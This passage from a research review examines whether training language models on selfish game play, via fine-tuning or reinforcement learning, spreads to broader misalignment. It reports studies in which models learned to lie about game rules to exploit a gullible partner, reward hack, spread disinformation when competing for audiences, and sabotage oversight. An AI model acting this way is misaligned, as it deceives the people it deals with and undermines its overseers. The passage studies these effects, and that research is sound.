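The paper describes the selfish model's answers as consistent with self-interest because it was less willing to buy the life-saving car when a family member was on board. But textbook self-interest puts no weight on relatives. The buyer of the life-saving car would die with or without a relative on board, so a selfish buyer should want the protective car in both cases. The selfish model had almost no interest in the protective car, and it gave the highest possible rating to the principle of saving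 the most lives.

The model's average of 20 for the life-saving car with a family member also reflects extreme answers rather than a lukewarm opinion. The spread that Lu and colleagues report matches 160 answers of zero and 40 answers of 100, so the model seems to have rejected both cars most of the time. That response is strange but not selfish, and the dilemmas give no sign that selfishness had spread to questions of life and death.

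The pricing test is harder to interpret, because cooperation between sellers harms buyers. Two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, seeing only past prices, past profits and their own notes. Both prompts told them to put the user's long-run profit first, and one added that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales. If each seller did the best it could against the other in a single round, both would charge about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.93.

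| Average price in the last 20 rounds | Prompt about profit | Prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o sellers | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two sellers after selfish training | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two sellers after moral training | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The selfish sellers cooperated less with each other than the GPT-4o sellers did, so buyers would have paid less. Someone who scored the models only on cooperation with their partner would have rated this as a worse result.

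The moral sellers charged even less, which the paper interprets as a sign of Kantian preferences. But under the formula behind their training, they should have charged at least as much as the selfish sellers. A Kantian seller chooses the price that would earn it the most if its rival charged the same, and that is the monopoly price. With only three runs for each pair and prompt, the order of the three models could also be partly due to chance.

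*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a later proposal for regulating AI from three of the same researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu), describes the selfish sellers as settling at monopoly prices. The averages in the original paper don't support that. Even with the prompt about profit, these sellers' average price ended up only a little more than halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

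Lu and colleagues also report surprisingly good results for "the fine-tuned model" on four standard safety benchmarks. It scored 0.84 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help), compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions designed to reveal social bias. It also refused fewer harmless requests, and its factual accuracy hardly changed.

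Training on selfishness probably didn't improve the jailbreak scores. Lu and colleagues don't identify which fine-tuned model took the tests, either in the main text or in the appendix on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues give the same scores and credit them to Kantian training. The selfish model therefore has no clearly reported safety result, and the scores can't count as evidence that selfish training is harmless. Lu and colleagues also didn't test a copy trained on an equal amount of unrelated material, so it is unclear whether the moral content of the examples caused the improvement.

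### A model that studied economics problems

Lu and colleagues trained their models on a single game. For *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,100 problems of 15 kinds, covering game theory, logic and common errors in human decision-making. They used 1,800 of these to train Recon, a small model with seven billion parameters. Some problems dealt with how the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in repeated games, so the training did not teach only defection.

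A larger model wrote solutions to the problems, and the researchers fine-tuned Recon on the 868 that reached the right answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Unlike models trained on their own payoff in a game, Recon was never rewarded for getting more than another player.

On 300 problems not used in training, correct answers rose from 145 to 186. Zhou and colleagues then had Recon play ten games against itself, 20 times each, and counted how often the two copies reached a Nash equilibrium. The overall rate rose from 59 to 69 percent. These are the figures for the five games in which both players move at once, with an average for the other five.

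| | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 95% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 50% | 60% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 10% | 20% |
| Wait-Go Game | 25% | 65% |
| Duopolistic Competition | 15% | 10% |
| Average of five games played in turns | 79% | 86% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the untrained model already reached mutual defection, the only equilibrium, in 19 of its 20 games. Training could add only one more, so the result can't show whether studying economics made Recon less cooperative.

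Two-thirds of the improvement in the simultaneous games came from the Wait-Go Game, where players do badly if both go, and reach equilibrium and do well if one goes while the other waits. The Stag Hunt also rewards coordination. Two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together and each hunting hares are both equilibria, so a higher equilibrium rate could come from more trust or from more caution.

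Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training gave Recon an "equilibrium prior", a tendency to look for equilibria. They present this as a promising way to align agents. It may well be a useful skill, but it doesn't always lead to cooperation. A player with this tendency will wait for someone in the Wait-Go Game but defect against the same person in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Recon also played ten competitive games against GPT-4o-mini, ten times each. Its average win rate rose from 49 to 56 percent, and in a negotiation game it won nine of ten matches instead of seven. Those two extra wins could easily be luck, and even a reliable improvement could come from either tougher bargaining or better arithmetic.

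The main results don't include any measure of generosity, trustworthiness or honesty, such as a dictator game. The experiment shows that training on problem sets can improve a model's play in new games, but it doesn't show whether the training also changes how the model uses an advantage over other players.

### Text that only describes behaviour

Worked solutions give the model answers to imitate, but much of an economics textbook only describes behaviour, such as how a rational consumer chooses or why a cartel breaks down. It isn't obvious that training on descriptions of selfish behaviour should make a model behave selfishly.

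The best evidence that descriptions can matter comes from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so they controlled all the training text. For some models, they added millions of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One set showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and another showed them behaving badly. The documents made up about 1 percent of the training text.

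The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. About two-thirds of the scenarios resembled situations covered in the invented documents. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option.

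| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which spread to scenarios they didn't cover, while those about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not spread. The model trained on the bad-behaviour documents chose the harmful option 51 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. This looks more like a loss of the ordinary model's mild preference for good conduct than an attraction to bad conduct.

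Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same later training as helpful assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about good AIs chose the harmful option in 9 percent of scenarios, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had been given text about bad AIs throughout pretraining now behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier for later training to target. However, bad examples added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in harmful choices.

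If descriptions of selfishness work in the same way, their effect may depend on when a model is trained on them and on what training follows, and it may be smaller than the effect of describing generosity. But Tice and colleagues used documents about AI systems and told the model in their tests that it was one, whereas *Homo economicus* describes human beings or firms. A language model could learn a great deal about how such agents behave without taking any of it as a guide to its own behavior.

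In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about whether Claude, the company's own model, tends to reward hack. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The documents discussed this tendency without demonstrating it. The models reward hacked more or less afterwards, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues present this as preliminary work, but it shows that training on descriptions of a behavior can change how often a model does it, at least when the descriptions are of a model like itself.

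*Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to the games that economists use. It trained models on descriptions of AI users as either considerate or antisocial, then gave the models $10 in a trust game. In the main experiment, on a Qwen model, those trained on the considerate descriptions sent more money to strangers and predicted they would get more back. But even the models trained on the antisocial descriptions sent more than the original model, although their questionnaire answers showed less trust. Since both kinds of description increased the amount sent, the increase can't come only from how they portrayed people.

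The results for another model, OLMo, were closer to what one might expect. It sent strangers $3.40 after the considerate descriptions and $1.10 after the antisocial ones, compared with $2.30 before the training. But after the antisocial descriptions, it predicted that a partner to whom it had sent the full $10 would return slightly more. Lower predicted returns therefore don't explain why it sent less, though its answers to the two questions may be unrelated.

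The effect also disappeared when the models in the main experiment saw a record of ten exchanges in which their partner had returned the favour. They then sent about $9 regardless of which descriptions they had read. What they had read about people in general mattered only when they knew nothing about their partner. The same may be true of an economics text that only makes a model more pessimistic.

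No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on economics textbooks, or on prose about game theory, and then tested whether it cooperates less. Such an experiment wouldn't have to be expensive, because Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices a good deal by adding about half a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented text at the end of pretraining. Researchers could train one copy of a model on chapters that assume self-interest, another on chapters that recommend it as the rational way to live, and a third on economics that doesn't model how people behave, such as the history of central banking. Evidence from people suggests that the chapters recommending self-interest would be the most likely to change behaviour.

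Even a careful version of this experiment could miss an effect that already exists, because ordinary pretraining text contains so much economics that a few more chapters may add little. Tice and colleagues got around the same problem by also training a model on text with most discussion of AI removed. An equivalent test for economics would mean removing the subject from a model's pretraining text and checking whether that model shared more of its money than one trained on the full text.

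## Models rewarded for their own payoff

A model fine-tuned on worked solutions imitates selfish answers that somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning doesn't require written answers, because it rewards the model for the points it earns. If such rewards can make a model less generous elsewhere, a developer could cause the change by accident, for example by rewarding a purchasing agent for the money it saves.

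### Defecting against a cooperative partner

The most direct test comes from a 2025 workshop paper. Jiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise a language model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave both the original and the trained model the dictator game, a measure called Social Value Orientation and a narcissism questionnaire. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

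Researchers measure Social Value Orientation by asking someone to choose how to divide points with another person. Suppose the options are 80 points each, 90 for yourself and 40 for the other, or 80 for yourself and none for the other. A prosocial person picks the first and an individualistic person picks the second. A competitive person picks the third, which gives the biggest lead. Textbook self-interest predicts the second choice, because a selfish player wants the most points and doesn't care about being ahead. A move towards individualistic answers therefore suggests that the model gave less weight to the other person's payoff but didn't start trying to reduce it.

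The Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire comes closer to measuring general character, because it covers feeling special and looking down on other people, and *Homo economicus* has no reason to do either.

Because the opponent was cooperative, the result is also easier to interpret than that of the human experiment it most resembles. In Peysakhovich and Rand's *Habits of Virtue*, players in the selfish environment defected and were defected against, so either experience could have made them less generous. Jiao and colleagues' model acted selfishly towards a partner that cooperated, so its training gave little evidence that others are selfish.

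However, the paper's abstract doesn't name the model, give the size of the changes or mention a control. A dictator who used to give 50 coins, for example, could have dropped to 45 or to none. The missing control matters more, because other kinds of training can also lower cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of released models at different stages of their ordinary training. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where players could see up to forty past rounds, the pretrained models cooperated about 54 percent of the time, the fine-tuned ones 14 percent and the final ones 10 percent. Liu and colleagues hadn't trained any of these models to play selfishly. A suitable control for Jiao and colleagues' model would be a copy rewarded in the same game for the two players' combined points.

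The result might also depend on the choice of model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) had various models play a game in which players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking 75 percent of the pot. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the wording of the prompt or what happened if nobody took the pot.

Some independent evidence suggests that selfishness could spread between games. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) found an adjustment to a model's internal activity that made it more or less generous in the dictator game. The same adjustment also changed how it played the ultimatum, public goods and trust games. But the evidence on whether reinforcement learning has broad effects is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models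 that learned to exploit flaws in their scoring but changed very little otherwise, while *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* reports that rewarding good conduct improved results on dozens of other tests.

### Three rewards for one game

A related experiment used Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, to compare three rewards in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first was the model's own points, the second penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and the third was the two players' combined points. Since the game stayed the same, differences between the resulting models should come mainly from the rewards. Jiao and colleagues' abstract does not include such a comparison.

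The models' learned behavior partly carried over to four other two-player, two-move games and to prompts that left out the payoffs. The prompts without payoffs are revealing because a model can't work out the most profitable move from them, so it has to fall back on whatever habit it has acquired. But in all of these tests the model still had to pick one of two familiar moves, which is a much smaller step than going from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a questionnaire about narcissism.

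The researchers also swapped the meanings of the two words that stood for the moves. A model should then switch words if it had learned a strategy, but not if it had learned to prefer a word. The answers suggested that part of the learning was tied to the words, so some of the apparent spread to other games could come from the new prompts using the same two words. A dictator game that asks for a number of coins would avoid this problem.

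The researchers also tested whether a model could unlearn selfish play. They first rewarded it for its own points, then switched to one of the moral rewards, and it gave up some but not all of its selfish play. This is encouraging for a developer who discovers the problem late, though cooperating again in the training game doesn't prove that any wider effects have gone.

### How many rounds count

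Rewarding a model for its own points can still favour very different behaviour depending on how much later rounds count. In this experiment's version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose Ben again plays tit-for-tat, and each later round counts δ times as much as the one before. In training, δ is called the discount factor, and it enters the calculation the same way as the chance of another round.

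| Ann's plan | Total if only this round counts (δ = 0) | δ = 1/3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 4 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 4 | 4.5 | about 21 |

Ann does best by always cooperating when δ is above one third. A model rewarded only for the points it earns in the current round will instead learn to defect against the same partner. That policy is short-sighted as well as selfish, because it earns the model fewer points over a long game.

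These two lessons could spread differently. A dictator game has no later rounds, so a short-sighted player who cares about the recipient can still be generous. In a long business relationship, a short-sighted agent might cheat a supplier who would have brought its owner far more money over the years. Someone who saw only the cheating might conclude that the agent had become greedier, but a greedier, more patient agent would have kept the supplier happy.

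Liu and colleagues found that trained models' choices also depended on whether the instructions described a final round or possible further rounds, even when the records of past play were identical. If an evaluation doesn't specify whether the game may continue, researchers could mistake a model's assumption about the game's length for a lack of concern for the other player.

### Training against a copy

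Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when Piche and colleagues trained them on a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. Short-sightedness can't explain this, because always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner would be worth about 19.5 points in total under those settings, compared with 10.5 for always defecting. But the models trained against copies of themselves, not against a tit-for-tat partner.

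The usual explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner doesn't reliably punish defection, defecting earns more, so training makes defection more likely. But the partner is also learning to defect, so both end up at the equilibrium of mutual defection.

Piche and colleagues found the same pattern in two bargaining games. In the first, two players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. In a simpler example, there are ten books, each worth 10 points to Ann and 1 to Ben, and ten hats, each worth 1 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Each player says how many books and hats they want. If they ask for more than ten of either item in total, the game divides that item in proportion to their requests.

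| | Ben asks for the hats | Ben asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann asks for the books** | 100, 100 | 50, 105 |
| **Ann asks for everything** | 105, 50 | 55, 55 |

Ann gains only 5 points by also asking for Ben's hats, but Ben loses 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains very little and does a lot of damage. In the full game, the trained models still learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including the ones they valued less.

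The second game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and the two split ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins they want. If the winner always takes all ten, the players average 50 points each over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten, they get five coins each and average 27.5 points, which is exactly what the trained models earned.

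Surprisingly, these models had become greedy but still reported their hands to each other truthfully before both requesting all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the other player was going to request all the coins regardless of what it was told.

These prompts all told the models to maximise their total points, so the models may have changed partly because they got better at following that instruction. Piche and colleagues also tested the models only on the games used in training. They show convincingly that ordinary training can make models greedy within a game, but provide no evidence that the greed spreads to other settings.

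### Partners who believe lies or retaliate

Piche and colleagues got a quite different result when they trained a small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against a new partner, GPT-OSS-120B. This much larger OpenAI model was set to reason only briefly and did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to take advantage of it.

The Qwen model sometimes exploited GPT-OSS by lying about the rules. When both players knew that GPT-OSS held rock and Qwen held scissors, the Qwen model might say that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins. GPT-OSS accepted such claims. In one exchange, its reasoning dealt only with arithmetic and didn't mention that its partner might be deceiving it. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, learned to exploit it in a similar way, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

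The same reward made the model greedy but honest when it played against a copy of itself, and deceptive when its partner was gullible. Nobody rewarded the model for lying itself, but lying earned it more points from a partner who believed it. Training with a gullible partner is therefore more worrying, since dishonesty could do harm in many tasks unrelated to dividing coins. Testing whether the dishonesty carries over to such tasks would require questions where the model has no points to gain, such as whether it admits a mistake to a user.

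Piche and colleagues also trained a model to maximize its own points against a fixed partner that cooperated but punished greed. The model learned to cooperate because it couldn't find a way to earn more by exploiting its partner.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without designing such a partner. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, against a diverse set of other players. Because the players varied, the agents learned to work out whom they were facing during a game and adapt. This made them open to extortion, in which one player uses threats to push the other into concessions. With both sides able to apply this pressure, they ended up cooperating.

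Opponents probably need to be more diverse than a few versions of the same model. In one test, Piche and colleagues had models play against saved earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one, with no other change to ordinary training. The models still became greedy in every run. Earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy may not punish greed any more reliably than the current version.

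### Making reciprocity pay

The retaliating partner came from a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each move a score called its advantage, which measures how much better things went for the player than they usually do in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term that depends on both players. For Ann's move in round t, the total credit is:

credit_t = A_t + βγ · B_t · (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

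A is Ann's advantage in each round, B is Ben's, γ is the discount factor, and β is the weight on the added term. The part in brackets measures how well Ann has done recently, with the latest rounds counting most. Ann gets extra credit for moves that help Ben when it is positive and for moves that hurt him when it is negative.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann can make a generous move, which lowers her advantage by 1 point and raises Ben's by 3, or a greedy move, which raises hers by 1 and lowers Ben's by 3.

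| | Ordinary credit (β = 0) | Ann's record is +2 | Ann's record is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous move | −1 | +1.7 | −3.7 |
| Greedy move | +1 | −1.7 | +3.7 |

Ordinary training always leads to greed. With the added term, Ann learns to be generous after things go well for her and greedy after they go badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. The method counts Ben's points only as a means of raising Ann's. It assumes that Ben tends to repeat whatever works for him, so Ann benefits in the long run if the behaviour that suits her also earns him points.

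In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained this way cooperated with each other and with partners who always cooperated, and lost only the first round to partners who always defected. They also did well in the bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, pairs averaged 41.6 points, compared with 27.5 for greedy pairs. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy models, and the 41.6 average includes them. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

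When Piche and colleagues removed the added term by setting β to zero and kept everything else the same, the models went back to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But β can also be too large. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so a model can increase its credit by doing badly when its partner does badly too.

Piche and colleagues got good results with this method only on the Qwen-2.5 family. When they used the same settings on an OLMo model, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. Training also requires the partner's scores, which competing companies might not want to share, though the finished model doesn't need them.

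Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the bargaining games. Rewarding models for their combined points was also a poor substitute. In Trust-and-Split, these models earned nearly the maximum together, but only 17.5 points against a greedy partner, who got 50.6.

Models trained with Advantage Alignment behaved well towards partners who could punish them but took some advantage of those who never did. In the game with hats and books, they earned 134 points against partners who always cooperated, while those partners earned 103. This suggests that they aren't kinder than the greedy models. A recipient in a dictator game can't punish anyone, so these models might give very little there, even though they cooperate reliably with each other.

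### Training models to win

Developers also train models on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The purpose is usually to improve reasoning. *GameSmith* (2026) lists several such projects, each using one to six hand-written games, and describes the shortage of games as the main obstacle. If programs can generate new games, models may soon spend much more of their training competing against opponents.

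A selfish player and a moderately kind one play a zero-sum game the same way, so rewarding a model for its own payoff in such a game doesn't favor selfishness over moderate kindness. Suppose a player gives weight 1 − ρ to their own payoff and ρ to the other player's, as in the model of social preferences used earlier. If the player wins x points, the other loses x, so the result is worth (1 − ρ)x − ρx, or (1 − 2ρ)x, to the player. For any ρ below a half, more points are always better. A player with ρ at 0.4, who would give up 5 points to gain a partner 10, therefore plays a zero-sum game exactly as *homo economicus* does.

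A reward for winning therefore doesn't directly push a model to care less about others, provided it already cares somewhat more about itself. In a social dilemma, a player with ρ at 0.4 may pass up points that a selfish player would take, so a reward for points discourages that restraint. On this reasoning, training on chess should harm cooperation less than training on the Prisoner's Dilemma. It could still do some harm, since a model trained only against opponents may treat a new partner as an opponent.

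The results published so far mostly concern skill. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models through self-play on a mixture of cooperative and competitive games, and found that they performed better in systems where several models work together. But agents in such systems normally share a goal, and a model can work very well with others on a mathematics problem and still keep all the money in a dictator game. Testing the trained models with a dictator game and a few questions about honesty would take very few resources compared with the training.

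### The goal or the habit

In all these experiments, what a model learned depended on the reward, the partner and how many rounds counted, so "rewarded for its own payoff" covers more than one kind of training. Jiao and colleagues used a cooperative partner. If they had used a tit-for-tat partner and a reward that counted later rounds, the same selfish goal would have favoured cooperation.

It isn't clear what a model carries over from such training to other situations. It might adopt the goal of maximising its own points, and then it should give little in the dictator game whichever partner it trained with. Or it might carry over the behaviour it practised, so a model that had learned to cooperate for selfish reasons might become more generous.

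The evidence from humans favours habit as the explanation. Peysakhovich and Rand paid players in both of their environments for their own points, so both groups had the same incentive to be selfish. Players from the environment where cooperation paid later gave away more than twice as much in the dictator game as the others did. Language models may differ, especially when their prompts state the goal in every round, as Piche and colleagues' prompts did.

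Researchers could help settle this by training two copies of a model with the same reward for their own points, one against a partner that always cooperates and the other against one that plays tit-for-tat. If both then kept more money in a dictator game, the selfish goal would probably have spread. If only the first did, companies could keep rewarding their agents for profit and focus on training them with partners that can't be exploited.

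## Narrow training in other fields that changed a model's general behaviour

Few experiments have trained models on selfish play, and most of them tested the models on more games. Researchers know much more about narrow training on faulty code and bad advice, which can change how a model answers questions on almost any subject. Whether selfish play could do the same depends on why that training affected behaviour so broadly, and researchers disagree about the reason.

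### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About a fifth of its answers to eight such questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o's almost never were.

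A control experiment shows that the insecure code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. What a model learns from an answer therefore seems to depend on why someone would give it. Giving someone insecure code suggests bad intentions if the security hole is hidden from them, but not if they asked for it to teach a class.

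Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results at OpenAI with ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers from a single field became broadly misaligned, while models fine-tuned on correct answers didn't. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on subtle errors became slightly more misaligned than those trained on absurd ones.

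Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for answers that a grader judged inaccurate, and it became misaligned even though it had no bad answers to imitate. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy for a model to learn, perhaps because pretraining has already given it some representation of bad behaviour. Training a model only on points, without selfish examples, could therefore still have broad effects.

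Misalignment can also appear when only a minority of the training examples are bad. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were subtly wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the examples had to be bad.

### Where a selfish solution falls

A selfish solution to a game is usually correct, and Lu et al. and Piche et al. asked for it in their prompts. Any loss falls on the other player, not the user who asked. So this kind of training looks more like training on insecure code for a class than training on code with a hidden security hole.

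Other kinds of selfish training look worse. If the prompt doesn't set a goal and the training still rewards keeping all the money, following instructions can't explain the selfishness. Piche and colleagues trained a model against a gullible partner, and it learned to lie about whether scissors beat rock. Lying to a partner is much closer to hiding a flaw in someone's program, even if the lie earns the user more points.

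There is also evidence that training examples can have broad effects without harming anyone. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples by Anders Woodruff in which an assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also became misaligned. Perhaps the examples suggest someone who enjoys being contrary, and contrary characters in the pretraining text tend to behave badly in other ways. If so, the legitimate-purpose control is less reassuring about selfish play, because greed is surely more typical of a bad character than unpopular taste is.

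An experiment could settle this by varying the user's request while keeping the model's selfish move the same. The user would ask for the textbook solution for an exam in one set of training examples, describe the game without giving a goal in a second, and ask for a fair split but get the greedy one in a third. If training on games affects a model the way training on code does, the third set should change its behaviour most. No such experiment appears to have been published.

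Researchers would also have to choose the tests carefully. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They excluded answers that only expressed a desire for more power. A model that had only become stingier could therefore give no misaligned answers to their 44 questions and still keep everything for itself in a dictator game.

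### Risky bets, sales and votes

Some narrow training has used economic choices other than social dilemmas. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick riskier options, such as a gamble over a sure sum. The training examples never described the kind of person who would make these choices. When asked about itself afterwards, the model said it was inclined to take risks, while a model trained on the safe options described itself as cautious.

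Risk-taking is a closer comparison to selfish play than insecure code is, because a taste for gambling isn't a moral failing. The result shows that a habit learned from multiple-choice questions can affect a very different task. But when a model trained to take risks describes itself as risk-seeking, it is only describing its training accurately. Similarly, the model that Jiao and colleagues rewarded for defecting gave more individualistic answers on a questionnaire, but it may have been describing how it plays games without having become more selfish towards users.

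Training on financial risk has broader effects when someone else bears the risk. Models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In that training the assistant encourages someone else to take the risk, whereas in the multiple-choice training the model chose a gamble itself. This difference may also matter for training on selfish play. "I take the larger share" and "you should take the larger share" describe the same move, but only the second advises a user, and it isn't bad advice if the user wants money.

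El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for audiences, which is closer to what companies might do. Simulated customers, voters and social media users chose between competing messages, and the models learned from the successful ones. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful.

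Nobody had rewarded these models for lying, so this is good evidence that training models to compete for an audience can make them dishonest. It is not much evidence that the dishonesty spreads to other tasks, because El and Zou measured deception in the same sales pitches, campaign messages and posts that the models had learned to write. A model that learned to exaggerate in sales pitches may still be honest about a mistake in a user's spreadsheet.

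### Cheating with limited effects

Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. They found no broad misalignment on their 44 questions, but the model did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee it. These effects are narrower than one might expect, because reward hacking seems at first even more likely than selfish play to have broad effects, since the model gets the reward without doing the work the user wanted.

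The lack of broad misalignment fits the findings of *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, but Li and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which reward hacking did lead to emergent misalignment. The evidence is therefore mixed even for plainly dishonest behaviour, and it would be surprising if ordinary selfish moves in a game, which break no rules, reliably had a larger effect.

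In the deception result, the model had practised hiding its cheating, and the effects appeared in tasks that involve hiding things. This suggests testing a model that has learned to defect on tasks where it can gain at someone else's expense. Its behaviour may change most there, and hardly at all when a bored user asks for something to do.

### A character that was already there

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and those who would deliberately give bad medical advice are mostly bad in other ways too. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes these characters more prominent because imitating them helps the model predict the training answers. The effects extend far beyond medicine because these characters would also give bad answers about subjects such as bank robbery and ruling the world.

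The researchers looked for such a change inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that respond to particular kinds of text. They started with 2.1 million features and picked 1,000 that became more active after training on bad answers. They then turned each one up in the original model to see if it began to misbehave, and down in the misaligned models to see if they improved. Ten features stood out for their effect on the models' behaviour.

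The internal feature with the strongest effect responds mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. The feature had become more active in every misaligned model in the comparison and in none of the well-behaved ones. References to a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the reasoning of some versions of o3-mini trained on bad answers.

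This is good evidence that such features help cause the behaviour, though the word "persona" may make the change sound more unified than it is. Several of the ten features involve sarcasm and satire, and models trained on different bad answers misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on insecure code more often talked about control or violating people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

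If the persona explanation is right, a model trained on selfish play will take on whichever character best fits the training answers, which need not be a selfish one. A worked solution that calculates expected values and recommends defecting is what an economics tutor would write, and most economics tutors are polite and honest. The same move with a comment that only a fool would trust a stranger fits a nastier character. Moves given without any explanation fit a wider range of characters, so the effects of training on them are harder to predict.

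The persona explanation is also fairly easy to test. In the OpenAI experiments, the villain feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test. Researchers could check the same feature in a model that had learned to defect. If the feature's activity hadn't changed but the model gave less in the dictator game, the training probably changed how much weight the model gives to others rather than its general character.

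### Distance from the training examples

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest for questions similar to the training examples and fades as questions become less similar. They dispute the idea that a model acquires a general evil persona.

They measured similarity in the model before the harmful training. When a model reads a question, it represents the question internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. The researchers averaged the arrows for all the training examples and compared each test question with the average. The distance is

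distance = 1 − cos(angle between the question and the training average)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The team then trained the models on harmful examples and had GPT-5.4 rate how evil their answers to 822 real user questions were, from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73, so questions nearer the training examples tended to get more evil answers. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07 for the same models.

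That is a strong relationship for a measurement made before the training began, but the figure makes the method look a little better than it is. Li and colleagues grouped the questions into batches of up to 20 and correlated the batch averages, which smooths out much of the noise. They also report results from the layer that worked best in each model, though many other layers gave similar results. The distance would predict the answer to any single question much less reliably.

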